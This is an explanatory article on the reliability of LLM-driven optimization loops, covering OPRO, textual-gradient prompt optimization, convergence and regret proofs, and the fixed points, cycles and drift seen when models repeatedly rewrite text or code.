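# Reliability of LLM-Driven Optimization Loops: Convergence, Step Limits and Feedback in Iterative Planning

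## An LLM-driven optimization loop and its parts

In an LLM-driven optimization loop, a large language model (LLM) repeatedly proposes new versions of something, such as a prompt for another model, a computer program, a few numbers or a plan. A test measures each version, and the result goes into the prompt for the next proposal. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout, and only its prompt changes between rounds.

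Researchers have used such loops to improve programs for graphics chips, machine-learning pipelines, software exploits and the instructions given to AI agents, but the loops are still uncommon in everyday use. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated optimization, even simple prompt tuning. They hypothesize that adoption is low because the loops are hard to set up well.

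### The parts, shown on a delivery plan

Suppose a depot has one van and 20 stops to make, each with a time window. A plan is an order of stops plus a departure time. A simulator runs the plan using a table of travel times, and the score is the fraction of stops that the van reaches within their windows. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, too many to check one by one. Instead, a language model revises the plan over repeated rounds, a process we will call the delivery loop.

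The *artifact* is the plan, which the loop is meant to improve. The *proposer* is the language model that suggests the next version. The *evaluator* is the simulator; other loops use a test suite, a formal checker, a person or a second model. *Feedback* is whatever part of the evaluation reaches the proposer's next prompt, and it can be much less than the evaluator has computed. The simulator computes how many minutes late each stop is, but the prompt may contain only "0.60". An *acceptance rule* is the test that a proposed version must pass before it replaces the current one, and a *stopping rule* ends the loop.

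Write $x_t$ for the version in force at the start of round $t$, and $H_t$ for the record of earlier versions and results that the prompt includes. One round is then

$$y_t = P(x_t, H_t), \qquad (s_t, c_t) = E(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{if } y_t \text{ passes the acceptance rule} \\ x_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $P$ is the proposer, $y_t$ its proposal, $E$ the evaluator, $s_t$ the score and $c_t$ any accompanying comments. At the end of the round, the loop adds $(y_t, s_t, c_t)$ to the record, usually with some trimming to keep the prompt from getting too long. $P$ is normally random, so the same prompt can produce a different proposal on a second call. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same scheme, with an evaluator that maps a text to a score and "side information" such as error messages, and applies it without changes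 to code, prompts, whole agents and images.

For example, the starting plan $x_0$ might get 12 stops on time and score 0.60. The comments show that stop 7 is late because the van crosses the river twice. The proposer moves stop 7 forward, which gets 14 stops on time and raises the score to 0.70. The loop accepts a plan only if it scores strictly better, so this one becomes $x_1$. In the next round, the proposer reorders everything and scores 0.65. The rule rejects that plan, so $x_2 = x_1$, though the failed attempt can stay in the record as a warning. Without an acceptance rule, the loop would continue from the worse plan.

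The starting version affects the result. Nie and colleagues gave an LLM optimizer the same machine-learning task either as one function to edit or as a pipeline of several. On a house-price task, the best of five runs beat 75.6% of leaderboard entries when starting from the single function and 54.6% when starting from the pipeline. On a second task, the pipeline's best run did better, beating 86.6% of entries against 72.7% for the single function, although the average accuracies were almost identical.

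Stopping rules tend to get little attention. OptiCycle, an agent described in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (2026), writes a solver program, runs it, reads the output and revises the program. It stops when it makes a valid submission or when its execution budget runs out, and in the second case it has not necessarily converged on a solution.

### Optimization by Prompting

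*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) credits Optimization by Prompting (OPRO) with establishing the use of a language model as an optimizer in its own right. Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced OPRO at Google DeepMind in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023).

OPRO centers on the *meta-prompt*, the text sent to the proposer at every step. It contains a plain-language description of the task, a list of earlier solutions with their scores, and a request for a new solution that scores better. The list runs from worst to best, so the best solutions sit closest to where the model starts writing. In the team's tests, this order beat both the reverse order and a random one. The meta-prompt contains no written criticism, so the model has to infer from the scored examples what a better solution might look like.

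By default, OPRO calls the proposer eight times per step with the same meta-prompt, scores the results, and includes the best 20 solutions found so far in the next meta-prompt. Its only acceptance rule is *elitist retention*, which means always keeping the best versions and showing them to the proposer. OPRO has no single current version, and a poor proposal drops off the list once 20 better ones exist. The run ends when the model finds no further improvement or after a maximum number of steps, which was 200 in the prompt experiments.

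The main application was finding an instruction that makes a model better at grade-school maths problems. One run began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% accuracy on the training questions. By step 6 it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%, but it didn't reach 80.2% until step 107. Iteration contributed to the improvement, since none of 50 instructions generated in one go, with no scored history, beat the starting instruction.

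*Temperature* sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each next word, and so how much its proposals vary. At 0 the model picks the most likely word, and higher values make unlikely words more probable. Yang and colleagues tried five values from 0 to 2.0 and got the best results with the default of 1.0. At 0 and 0.5, the proposer often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps. At 1.5 and 2.0, it tended to ignore the history, and scores did not rise steadily.

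The OPRO paper also warns that low-scoring solutions in the history can throw off the next proposals, especially early in a run, because a model's output depends heavily on the examples in its prompt. This sometimes causes instability and large variance. The paper's results suggest that this can happen when a proposer merges two decent entries into one that scores well below both. With one scoring model, "Let's think step by step." reached 71.8% on the test questions and "Let's solve the problem together." reached 60.5%, but a sentence combining the two reached 49.4%. OPRO draws several proposals per step so that one bad proposal does not set the direction of the search. For a fixed total number of evaluations, eight per step worked better overall than one, two, four or sixteen.

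OPRO also tested route planning with the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. With 10 points, every model found the best route on all five test problems. With 20 points, GPT-4's routes were on average 1.4% longer than the best and the weaker text-bison's were 30.4% longer, while a decades-old insertion heuristic came within 0.2% of the best. With 50 points, GPT-4's routes were 11% longer than the best.

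Those models are several generations old, so their scores no longer indicate what a proposer can do. The shape of the curve may also have changed. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), Melcer, Chen and colleagues used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and saw accuracy level off quickly, whereas OPRO's had kept climbing. They suggest that newer models write a fairly complete prompt on the first attempt.

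### Textual gradients

OPRO's feedback consists of scores. The other common design adds a written diagnosis. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) collect cases that the current prompt gets wrong, ask a model what in the prompt could have caused the errors, and then ask it to edit the prompt based on that criticism. The written criticism is called the *textual gradient*.

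One of their examples concerns a prompt for spotting false political statements, which told the model to answer Yes if a statement was a lie and No if it was not. It failed on a senator's claim that small businesses were closing in record numbers, which the data set labels a lie. The criticism was that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible biases or agenda. The edited prompt mentions sources and the speaker's biases, but it also tells the model to answer Yes if the statement is *true*. This change reverses the meaning of the labels and has no basis in the criticism. A sensible criticism can therefore still lead to a harmful edit, which only a new evaluation will catch.

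The name comes from the training of neural networks. There a gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly, and training subtracts a small multiple of it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error and $\alpha$ for the step size. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, built a software framework on the analogy. It passes criticism backwards through a chain of model calls, from the final answer to the prompt that produced it, much as training passes gradients back through layers. They call the gradient a metaphor. In *ToolGrad* (2025) the update shrinks to one line, new prompt = LLM(old prompt, criticism), next to a reminder that no mathematical gradient is involved.

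This difference matters for reliability because a small enough step against a true gradient is certain to reduce a smooth error function, while an edit based on criticism may not reduce the error. Criticism also has no $\alpha$, so Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how large an edit to make. Melcer and colleagues tested the analogy by putting wrong answers into the evaluation on which the criticism was based. If criticism worked like a gradient, performance should have collapsed. They found no significant drop on three sets of science, logic and arithmetic questions, though their tests could reliably detect only large effects. They attribute most of the benefit to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping to the answer format, and little to any particular question. "Textual gradient" is best read as a name for written criticism that guides an edit.

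### What the loop edits, and what stays fixed

LLM optimizers have so far struggled when the artifact is a set of numbers. OPRO could fit a line with two coefficients, but in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues LLM optimizers stalled even on the sphere function, a sum of squares that conventional methods minimize easily, and results worsened sharply as the number of variables grew. Language models do better when the artifact has meaning that they can read, and prompts are the classic example. Another is a *skill*, a longer document of procedures, rules of thumb and known pitfalls that an agent reads before it starts work. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026, a different team from OPRO's) used such a document to raise GPT-5.5's score on a spreadsheet benchmark from 41.8% to 80.7%. The artifact can also be code. Agrawal and colleagues started from a ten-line agent for visual puzzles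 and ended with a system of over 300 lines, and accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 32.5% to 89.5%. Plans can be optimized too, and TextGrad's applications include radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues draw a distinction that applies across these kinds, between artifacts that solve a single case and artifacts that are reused. One patient's treatment plan or one day's delivery route only has to be good for that case, while a prompt or a skill has to work on cases that were not in the loop. A reusable artifact can overfit, which means it improves on the examples in the loop but less, or not at all, on new ones. In OPRO's prompt experiments, training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy.

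Unlike ordinary training, an LLM-driven optimization loop leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it needs only the ability to call the model. Its product is a text that people can inspect, correct and use elsewhere, whereas the changes training makes to weights are unreadable. For example, a spreadsheet skill from SkillOpt also worked in a different agent program. However, the proposer retains only what the prompt contains from one round to the next, so it may well repeat a failed attempt that the record omits.

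### Four questions about reliability

Anyone who claims that an LLM-driven optimization loop is reliable has to say whether it converges, what it converges to, how much a single round can change its output, and whether a better score means a result closer to the goal.

*Convergence*, or settling, can mean several things, and the existing proofs cover only some of them. In the delivery loop, the best plan so far might have settled, staying at 0.85 for 30 rounds, while new proposals still swing between 0.40 and 0.80. Separate runs may also end with different results. *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures this by repeating a run from the same start and taking the variance of the final errors, which is zero if every run ends with the same error.

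A loop can also converge on a poor solution. Yang and colleagues asked OPRO to minimize the function $(20-x)^2 + (y-x^2)^2$, whose lowest value, 0, lies at $x=20$, $y=400$. From a starting point such as (15, 15), where the value is 44,125, moving to (0, 0) lowers it to 400. The search often got stuck there because the remaining descent follows a narrow curved valley.

A single round can change the artifact a little or a lot, whether or not it improves the artifact. The proposer can move stop 7 or reorder all 20 stops in one reply, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. The difference matters to a driver who has loaded the van in order or a customer who has been promised delivery at ten o'clock, so some loops cap the change per round.

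Finally, the score is a *proxy*, a measurement that stands in for what people want. Melcer and colleagues traced the success of one of their best prompts on a set of logic puzzles to an instruction that the puzzles always have a definite answer. The instruction is false, since "unknown" is sometimes correct, but it raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. The delivery loop's score has the same weakness, because it treats a stop missed by one minute the same as a stop missed by six hours. A plan that leaves two customers until midnight to reach the other 18 on time scores 0.90, and it beats a plan that reaches 17 on time and the remaining three five minutes late.

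## Convergence: what it means and what has been proved

"The loop converged" can mean that the best score found has stopped improving, that the latest proposal has stopped changing, or that the best version found is optimal, meaning no possible version scores higher.

In almost any loop that records its best version, the best score eventually stops improving, however weak the proposer, because the recorded score never falls and has a ceiling. In the delivery loop, the score is the number of stops on time, from 0 to 20, so it can improve at most 20 times. It is hard to tell whether the last improvement has come. If each round has a 1% chance of producing a better plan, there is still a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that 30 rounds in a row will produce none.

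The latest proposal can stop changing at a poor version. For example, OPRO's proposer at temperature 0 repeated one instruction for tens of steps. The latest proposal can also keep changing long after the loop has stored the optimum. These later changes do no harm if people use only the stored version, but they matter if the depot uses each new plan on the day the model proposes it.

The strongest claim about quality is that a loop reaches the true optimum, although "optimum" here means the highest measured score, which is only a proxy for quality. In *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that a loop much like OPRO reaches this optimum, under assumptions that need some examination.

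### The proof for loops that keep their best versions

In Lee and colleagues' work, the artifact is a list of settings for a wireless network, such as the power of each transmitter, and a simulation or measurement scores it. Each prompt contains fixed instructions, a table of five lists with their scores, and a request for five new lists. Lee and colleagues compare two ways of filling the table. Elitist retention shows the model the five best lists found so far, while a newest-only rule shows it the five it has just proposed.

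The proof first shows that the number of possible tables is finite, because the model writes numbers with a fixed number of digits and a fixed vocabulary. In the main experiments, a setting consists of three power levels, each a whole number from 0 to 999. That makes 10⁹ possible settings and 10⁴⁵ possible tables of five settings.

These tables form a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. This is because the weights and instructions never change, a given setting always gets the same score, and the loop stores only the current table and the newest outputs. Two runs that reach the same table by different routes therefore have the same probabilities for the next table.

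A table is optimal if it contains at least one setting with the highest possible score. Under elitist retention, an optimal table stays optimal because only an equally good setting can replace a top-scoring one in the best five.

It remains to show that the loop gets into an optimal table at all. Suppose that from every non-optimal table the next round has some chance, however small, of finding an optimum. Since the number of tables is finite, one of these chances is the smallest, and we can call it $\varepsilon$. Then

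$$\Pr(\text{no optimum found after } t \text{ rounds}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^t \to 0.$$

Lee and colleagues make the same argument with matrices. The finite number of tables matters because with infinitely many, the chances could get arbitrarily close to zero, leaving no positive $\varepsilon$ to put into the formula.

The newest-only loop can lose an optimum. For this loop, the proof assumes that every table can be reached from every other in one round, so there is always some chance that the next five outputs are all non-optimal. The probability that the current table is optimal converges to a value below 1.

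### A two-state example

Suppose a loop is either at the optimum or not. Each round it has a 5% chance of finding the optimum if it isn't there, and a 20% chance of losing it if it is. If $a_t$ is the probability of being at the optimum after $t$ rounds, then

$$a_{t+1} = 0.80\,a_t + 0.05\,(1-a_t).$$

Setting $a_{t+1} = a_t$ gives $a = 0.05/(0.05+0.20) = 0.2$. If the loop starts away from the optimum, $a_t = 0.2\,(1-0.75^t)$. With retention, the loss rate is zero and $a_t = 1-0.95^t$.

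| Rounds | Latest proposal optimal, no retention | Stored version optimal, with retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 20% | 64% |
| 60 | 20% | 95% |
| 100 | 20% | 99% |

With retention, the loop takes 20 rounds on average to find the optimum. Without it, the probability that the current proposal is optimal settles at 20%, but the loop keeps entering or leaving the optimum about once every 12 or 13 rounds.

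*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a curve of the same form for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers to a set of questions. Accuracy after $t$ rounds is $U - \alpha^t(U - \text{Acc}_0)$, where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the starting accuracy and $U$ the ceiling. The example above is the case $U = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\text{Acc}_0 = 0$.

The loop without retention also takes 20 rounds on average to first reach the optimum, but it does not keep it. Saving the best version in a separate file would give the same probability of having the optimum as in the right-hand column. The basic search loop in Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026), *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, keeps such a record because the current version can be temporarily worse than the best one. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues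 also stores the best setting under both rules and returns it at the end. Their conclusion that a newest-only loop cannot identify the optimum is therefore too strong, since on their own assumptions the loop will eventually visit the optimum and the record will keep it. Their theorem shows only that the table in the prompt does not stay optimal.

### Where the premises may fail

The proof requires that every non-optimal table have some chance of leading to an optimal one. Lee and colleagues more or less assert this. In their appendix, they argue from the fact that elitist retention prevents moves to worse tables, but this does not show that a move to an optimal table is possible. A weaker premise would be enough, that every non-optimal table has some chance of leading to a strictly better one, because the loop could then reach an optimal table in stages.

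Even the weaker premise can fail, because many systems truncate the model's choices, for example by allowing only the $k$ most likely tokens (the units of text that a model writes one at a time) at each position. With $k = 40$ and one token per power level, the first setting in a reply can take at most 40³ = 64,000 of the 10⁹ possible values. The allowed values change when the table changes, so the optimum may become reachable later, but this is not guaranteed. At temperature 0, if the model's reply contains nothing good enough to enter the table, the next prompt is identical, so the loop produces the same reply forever.

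Experiments also give some reason for doubt. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), LLM agents tuned XGBoost, a program that makes predictions by combining decision trees. Every variant of the search ended in the same conventional region, with trees five to seven levels deep and moderate values for the other settings. CMA-ES, a standard numerical optimizer, found an unusual solution with eight levels that no LLM variant found. A finite number of runs can't show whether an LLM's chance of finding such a solution is zero or just tiny, but the difference hardly matters to someone who can run only a few hundred rounds.

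The theorem also assumes exact scores, since a noisy evaluator can let an inferior version replace the optimum through a lucky score. It assumes an unchanging model too, but Chacón Sartori and colleagues point out that providers' updates, new endpoints and changed default settings can all alter what a model proposes. A loop that retains its best version can still converge despite such changes, as long as the chance of finding the optimum in each round never drops below some fixed positive floor. Without a floor, it may not. If the chance is 1/4 in the first round, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the loop has a probability of 1/2 of never finding the optimum. The chance could also keep shrinking if the table fills up with near-copies of one good version and the proposer becomes less and less likely to try anything else.

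*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) also has a constant chance of success as its main premise. It models a loop in which a language model writes software and a formal verifier, a tool that checks programs mathematically, accepts or rejects it. The work passes through four stages in order, and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$. A stage then takes $1/\delta$ attempts on average, so the expected total is at most $4/\delta$, or 16 attempts if $\delta = 0.25$. All of the more than 90,000 trials reached verification, but they were simulations that drew waiting times from the same formula. They therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether a real model's fifth attempt at a bug is as likely to succeed as its first. If there are even a few programs that the model can never get verified, $\delta$ is zero for those, and the average number of attempts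 over all programs is infinite.

### What sets the speed

The same argument applies to blind random search that keeps the best version found, and such a search meets the reachability premise more securely than a language model does. A program that shuffles the 20 delivery stops at random will find the best order with probability 1. If only one order is optimal and the program tests a million plans per second, the search takes about 77,000 years on average. So the guarantee comes from the retention rule and would hold even for a proposer that learned nothing from the scores. The theorem also gives no useful estimate of speed, because $\varepsilon$ is unknown and may be extremely small.

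The simulations are more informative about speed than the theorem is. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, to set power levels for three pairs of transmitters and receivers. The loop with elitist retention beat a genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimization and random sampling, and came close to methods that use the exact mathematical model of the network. The newest-only loop did worse than random sampling. The table in the prompt therefore seems to matter a great deal for speed, although a separate record would be enough for eventual success.

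In a harder test, the loop chose the number of antennas, the number of users and the transmit power for a base station. Exhaustive search had found the optimum. With three models working in parallel, the elitist loop initially did worse than both random sampling and the genetic algorithm. Its gap to the optimum fell quickly after round 30, and by round 100 it was smaller than any other method's. By then the loop had tried about 1,500 of more than three million settings. These problems have only three variables, though, and Lee and colleagues expect the loop to struggle when the score has many local peaks.

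The proof also extends to $L$ models that see the same table and pool their proposals. If one model fails to improve the table with probability $\lambda$, then $L$ identical models all fail with probability $\lambda^L$. The expected gap to the optimum therefore shrinks by a factor of $\lambda^L$ per round, with $\lambda$ taken at the table that is hardest to leave. This factor is exact for one special distribution of starting tables and otherwise describes the long-run rate.

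To check the formula, they fitted the rate for one copy of Falcon3-7B, a small open model, and found that its gap to a good conventional algorithm shrank by about 1.3% per round. From that rate, the formula predicts 3.8% for three copies and 6.2% for five, and the measured rates were 4.1% and 6.0%. These are close, but any set of independent proposers, including random ones, would show a similar gain. Using more copies also doesn't save model calls. In the two-state example, five copies cut the average wait from 20 rounds to 4.4, which is 22 calls instead of 20.

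A model by Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, shows how much the proposer can contribute. A fresh attempt gets a random score from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A revision of a version that scores $x$ gets $\mu x$ plus random noise, so $\mu$ is the share of the earlier quality that survives revision. The best score after $n$ attempts then depends on $\mu$ as follows:

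- If $\mu < 1$, it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is no better in kind than repeated fresh attempts. Those reach roughly 3.2 on average after a thousand tries and 4.9 after a million.
- If $\mu = 1$, it grows linearly.
- If $\mu > 1$, it grows exponentially.

Merging two versions follows the same pattern. All three cases count the best score found so far, so retention is the same and only the proposer differs. Real scores have a ceiling, so exponential growth could describe only the early part of a run.

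Brandenberger and colleagues also prove that a loop can retain too little. In their puzzle, the loop must work out $n$ hidden bits from equations about them, and it can either draw a new equation at random or combine two that it has stored. With room for $w$ equations, even the best strategy needs on the order of $w + 2^{n-w}$ steps. For 30 bits, that is a few dozen steps with room for 30 equations and about a million with room for 10. This shows that keeping a short list can greatly increase the number of steps when the solution has to combine many pieces, but the puzzle is artificial and can't be used to determine how many prompts OPRO should keep.

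Chacón Sartori and colleagues think it is too early for a general theory of LLM proposals. The classical convergence results for genetic algorithms and simulated annealing (a search that sometimes accepts worse versions) assume properties that a language model's proposals do not automatically have. The theory of how models learn from their prompts is also incomplete. They recommend starting with narrower results about what a loop can achieve on a fixed budget, which is what most users need to know.

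### Proofs that treat edits as gradient steps

Several papers do prove rates, by assuming that written criticism behaves like a gradient. *Feedback Descent* (2025) shows that the expected gap to the best score shrinks by at least a constant factor per round:

$$\text{gap}_{t+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{a^2}{a^2+\sigma^2}\right)\text{gap}_t$$

Here $a$ measures how strongly the edits follow the true gradient on average, $\sigma$ is their random scatter, and $\kappa$ is larger when the score is harder to climb. With $\kappa = 10$, the gap shrinks by 10% per round if there is no scatter and by 1% if $\sigma = 3a$. If $a = 0$, the guarantee disappears. The guarantee also requires that the score change smoothly and have no point below its maximum where the gradient is zero.

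*MAPGD* (2025) obtains a slower rate, with an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Its argument is that merging suggestions from several agents produces an edit aligned with the true direction of improvement. *Agents of Diffusion* (2026) proves that, near a single rounded peak, the latest prompt moves closer to the best prompt on average in every round. With a fixed step size, the prompt ends up in a small region around the peak, and it reaches the peak itself only if the steps shrink.

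The mathematics is standard, but its conditions may not describe edits to text. A prompt has no obvious "true direction" of improvement, since changing one word is not a small step along a direction in the calculus sense. The tests by Melcer and colleagues also count against alignment, because criticism based on wrong answers did not significantly reduce performance. These rates remain conditional on the assumptions until someone measures $a$ for a real proposer.

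### Regret: counting every proposal

Other results bound *regret*, the total amount by which the versions used in each round fall short of the best possible one. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Meeting this condition is a stricter requirement than storing one good version. In the two-state example without retention, 80% of rounds fall short in the long run, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds even if a separate record already holds the optimum.

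*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that receives only written feedback, never a score. Its algorithm, HELiX, keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those that the feedback contradicts. If some action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it acts on the most optimistic hypothesis, which either works well or yields new information.

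The algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the difficulty of the problem. The average shortfall per round therefore falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. The difficulty term depends on how informative the feedback is. For a hidden sequence of five steps with ten options each, it is on the order of 100,000 if the feedback indicates only whether the whole sequence is right, and 50 if it identifies the first wrong step.

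The proof assumes that the learner can work out the rewards each hypothesis implies and tell whether feedback contradicts a hypothesis, and that the feedback is not systematically misleading. Xu and colleagues conjecture that the usual method, putting the history into a prompt and asking for the next action, has no such guarantee because it includes no deliberate exploration. In their experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX did better than this method at Battleship and Minesweeper. But the theorem covers only the ideal algorithm, which tracks every hypothesis, while the version they ran samples a few from the model.

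*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) studies how to choose among language models with the help of written feedback. It finds that informative comments lower the regret bound, while misleading ones only add a penalty to it. But if comments misled by the same amount in every round, that penalty would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The most recent of these results covers only selection. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that chooses each round among prebuilt prompts and model adapters (small add-ons to the weights). If the system learns after each round how every candidate would have done, and past choices have no lasting effects, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T \ln K/2}$ for $K$ candidates. With 100 candidates and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 48, or about 0.05 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar bound holds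 if the effects of a choice fade after a fixed number of rounds. If the effects can last forever, there are environments in which any method has a regret of at least $(T-1)/2$.

Kim and colleagues do not claim that the search for new prompts converges, and one of their experiments shows why the list of candidates matters. On Spider, a set of questions that a model answers by writing database queries, a selector that could change only the prompt came closer to its best candidate than a selector that could also change adapters came to its own. The prompt-only selector still got more questions wrong because its candidates did not include the stronger configurations.

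## Fixed points, cycles and drift in loops without a score

Many loops have no score. Someone asks a language model to make a text clearer, then gives it the result with the same instruction, and so on. Such a loop has no evaluator and no acceptance rule, so every proposal replaces the version before it, and a round shrinks to

$$x_{t+1} = P(x_t).$$

Elitist retention can't help here because, without scores, there is no best version to retain. Where the text ends up depends on the model, the instruction and how much earlier text stays in the prompt.

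A *fixed point* is a version that the loop returns unchanged, so that $P(x) = x$. A *cycle* is a series of versions that the loop repeats, such as A, B, A, B. *Local drift* is the change since the last round, and *global drift* is the change since the start. Small local drift can still add up to large global drift. Fifty rounds that each change 2% of a text can replace nearly all of it, or they can make and undo the same edit. If the delivery loop moves the original first stop one place later in each round, consecutive plans look almost the same, but after 19 rounds that stop is at the end of the route.

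An *attractor* is a version, or a group of similar versions, that a loop tends to settle into and return to after a small disturbance. Its *basin* is the set of versions that lead the loop to it. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, distinguishes three kinds of loop. A *contractive* loop eventually stays within one group of texts with similar meanings, an *oscillating* loop keeps moving between a few such groups, and an *exploratory* loop wanders without settling into any.

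If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt and its texts have a maximum length, the loop must eventually return to an earlier version and then repeat everything that followed it. The loop therefore always ends in a fixed point or a cycle, though the cycle may be too long to observe. A model with random replies can change a text it previously left unchanged, so whether a text is a fixed point is a matter of probability.

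### Exact and approximate convergence

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers and asked it ten times in a row to improve the writing of each abstract while preserving every claim and number. They measured local drift by *edit distance* (the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other) divided by the length of the longer text.

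The edits shrank quickly. At temperature 0, the first round changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. At the default temperature, the average change closely followed the curve

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070.$$

The first term falls by about 60% per round. The second is a floor of 0.7%, or about ten characters in a 1,500-character abstract. At that level, the model keeps adjusting hyphens and phrases.

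Because of these leftover edits, the team tested for convergence in two ways. *Exact* convergence requires the text to come back unchanged. *Approximate* convergence requires two consecutive rounds that each change less than 2% of the text and alter its word count by less than 3%.

| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Converged approximately | 100% | 100% |
| Came back identical at least once | 94% | 100% |
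| Came back identical in round ten | 56% | 92% |
| Average time to approximate convergence | 2.4 rounds | 1.4 rounds |
| Average time to first identical return | 4.7 rounds | 2.6 rounds |

At the default temperature, 47 abstracts came back unchanged in at least one round, but only 28 did so in the last round. A single unchanged return is weak evidence of a lasting fixed point, because a text with a 25% chance of coming back unchanged in each round has a 94% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. At temperature 0, four abstracts changed in the last round after coming back unchanged earlier. A fully deterministic model would have kept returning the same text, so some randomness evidently remained at temperature 0.

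The exact test rejects a text that is finished except for one comma that keeps changing. The approximate test accepts a loop that changes 1.9% of the text in every round and never stops, so it also needs a check on global drift. Both tests miss a loop that alternates between two clearly different texts. Detecting that cycle requires comparing each version with the one from two rounds earlier.

### Cycles

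In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. Versions from even rounds resembled one another, as did versions from odd rounds. In one example, GPT-4o-mini described a Senate voting rule as a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9. They measured this pattern with $\tau$, which is 1 minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier. It was 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, so texts two rounds apart differed by 17% and 40% on average. These are loose cycles between two groups of wordings, with few exact repeats. A fixed point would score 1, as would an exact two-round cycle, so $\tau$ indicates a cycle only if consecutive versions differ more than versions two rounds apart.

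The cycles were hard to break. In tests on longer paragraphs, they persisted despite a random choice among four prompts and a rotation among four models. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered $\tau$ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. When the team showed the model both the current and previous versions and required something different from either, the loop settled into a cycle of three.

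Wang and colleagues say the pattern arises because a paraphrase can be paraphrased back. The instruction probably matters too, because a request for a paraphrase rules out leaving the text unchanged. The loop can alternate between the two most likely wordings but can't stay on either. Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms, which makes a fixed point much easier to reach. Their fast convergence may not carry over to an instruction that demands a change each time.

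Repeated changes to programs show a similar narrowing. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models make 300 successive changes to small programs that steer an agent around a grid, and accepted every valid change. They reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps its branches and loops but drops details such as whether the agent turns left or right. In 87% of runs, more than 93% of the changes led back to a skeleton the run had already produced, so such a run found at most about 20 new skeletons. A conventional operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, did not show comparable narrowing. The result held across different prompts and models, so a long list of proposals from a language model may contain far fewer distinct ideas than proposals.

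### Drift that similarity scores miss

Edit distance counts characters, so it can be large between two sentences that mean the same thing. Tacheny therefore measured drift with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. He adjusted the similarity scores to match human ratings, with 1 as the highest score. He ran each of his two loops for 50 rounds with a small DeepSeek model (8 billion parameters), starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations."

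One loop summarized the current sentence and then negated its main idea "in an abstract way". Similarity between consecutive sentences was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original sentence was mostly below 0.2. The sentences formed no stable group, so Tacheny classified this loop as exploratory.

The other loop rewrote the sentence to sound slightly more natural "while preserving the meaning exactly". Consecutive versions had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. Tacheny classed the loop as contractive, but his printed list of versions shows that the meaning changed. "Generations" became "eras" in the first round and later dropped out. A "shared emotional vocabulary" appeared in round 20. By round 50, the sentence had grown from 11 words to 27 and described music as a unifying force "for centuries" that fosters connections across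 "time zones". The original did not mention emotions, centuries or time zones. The similarity scores did not show which claims the loop had added or lost.

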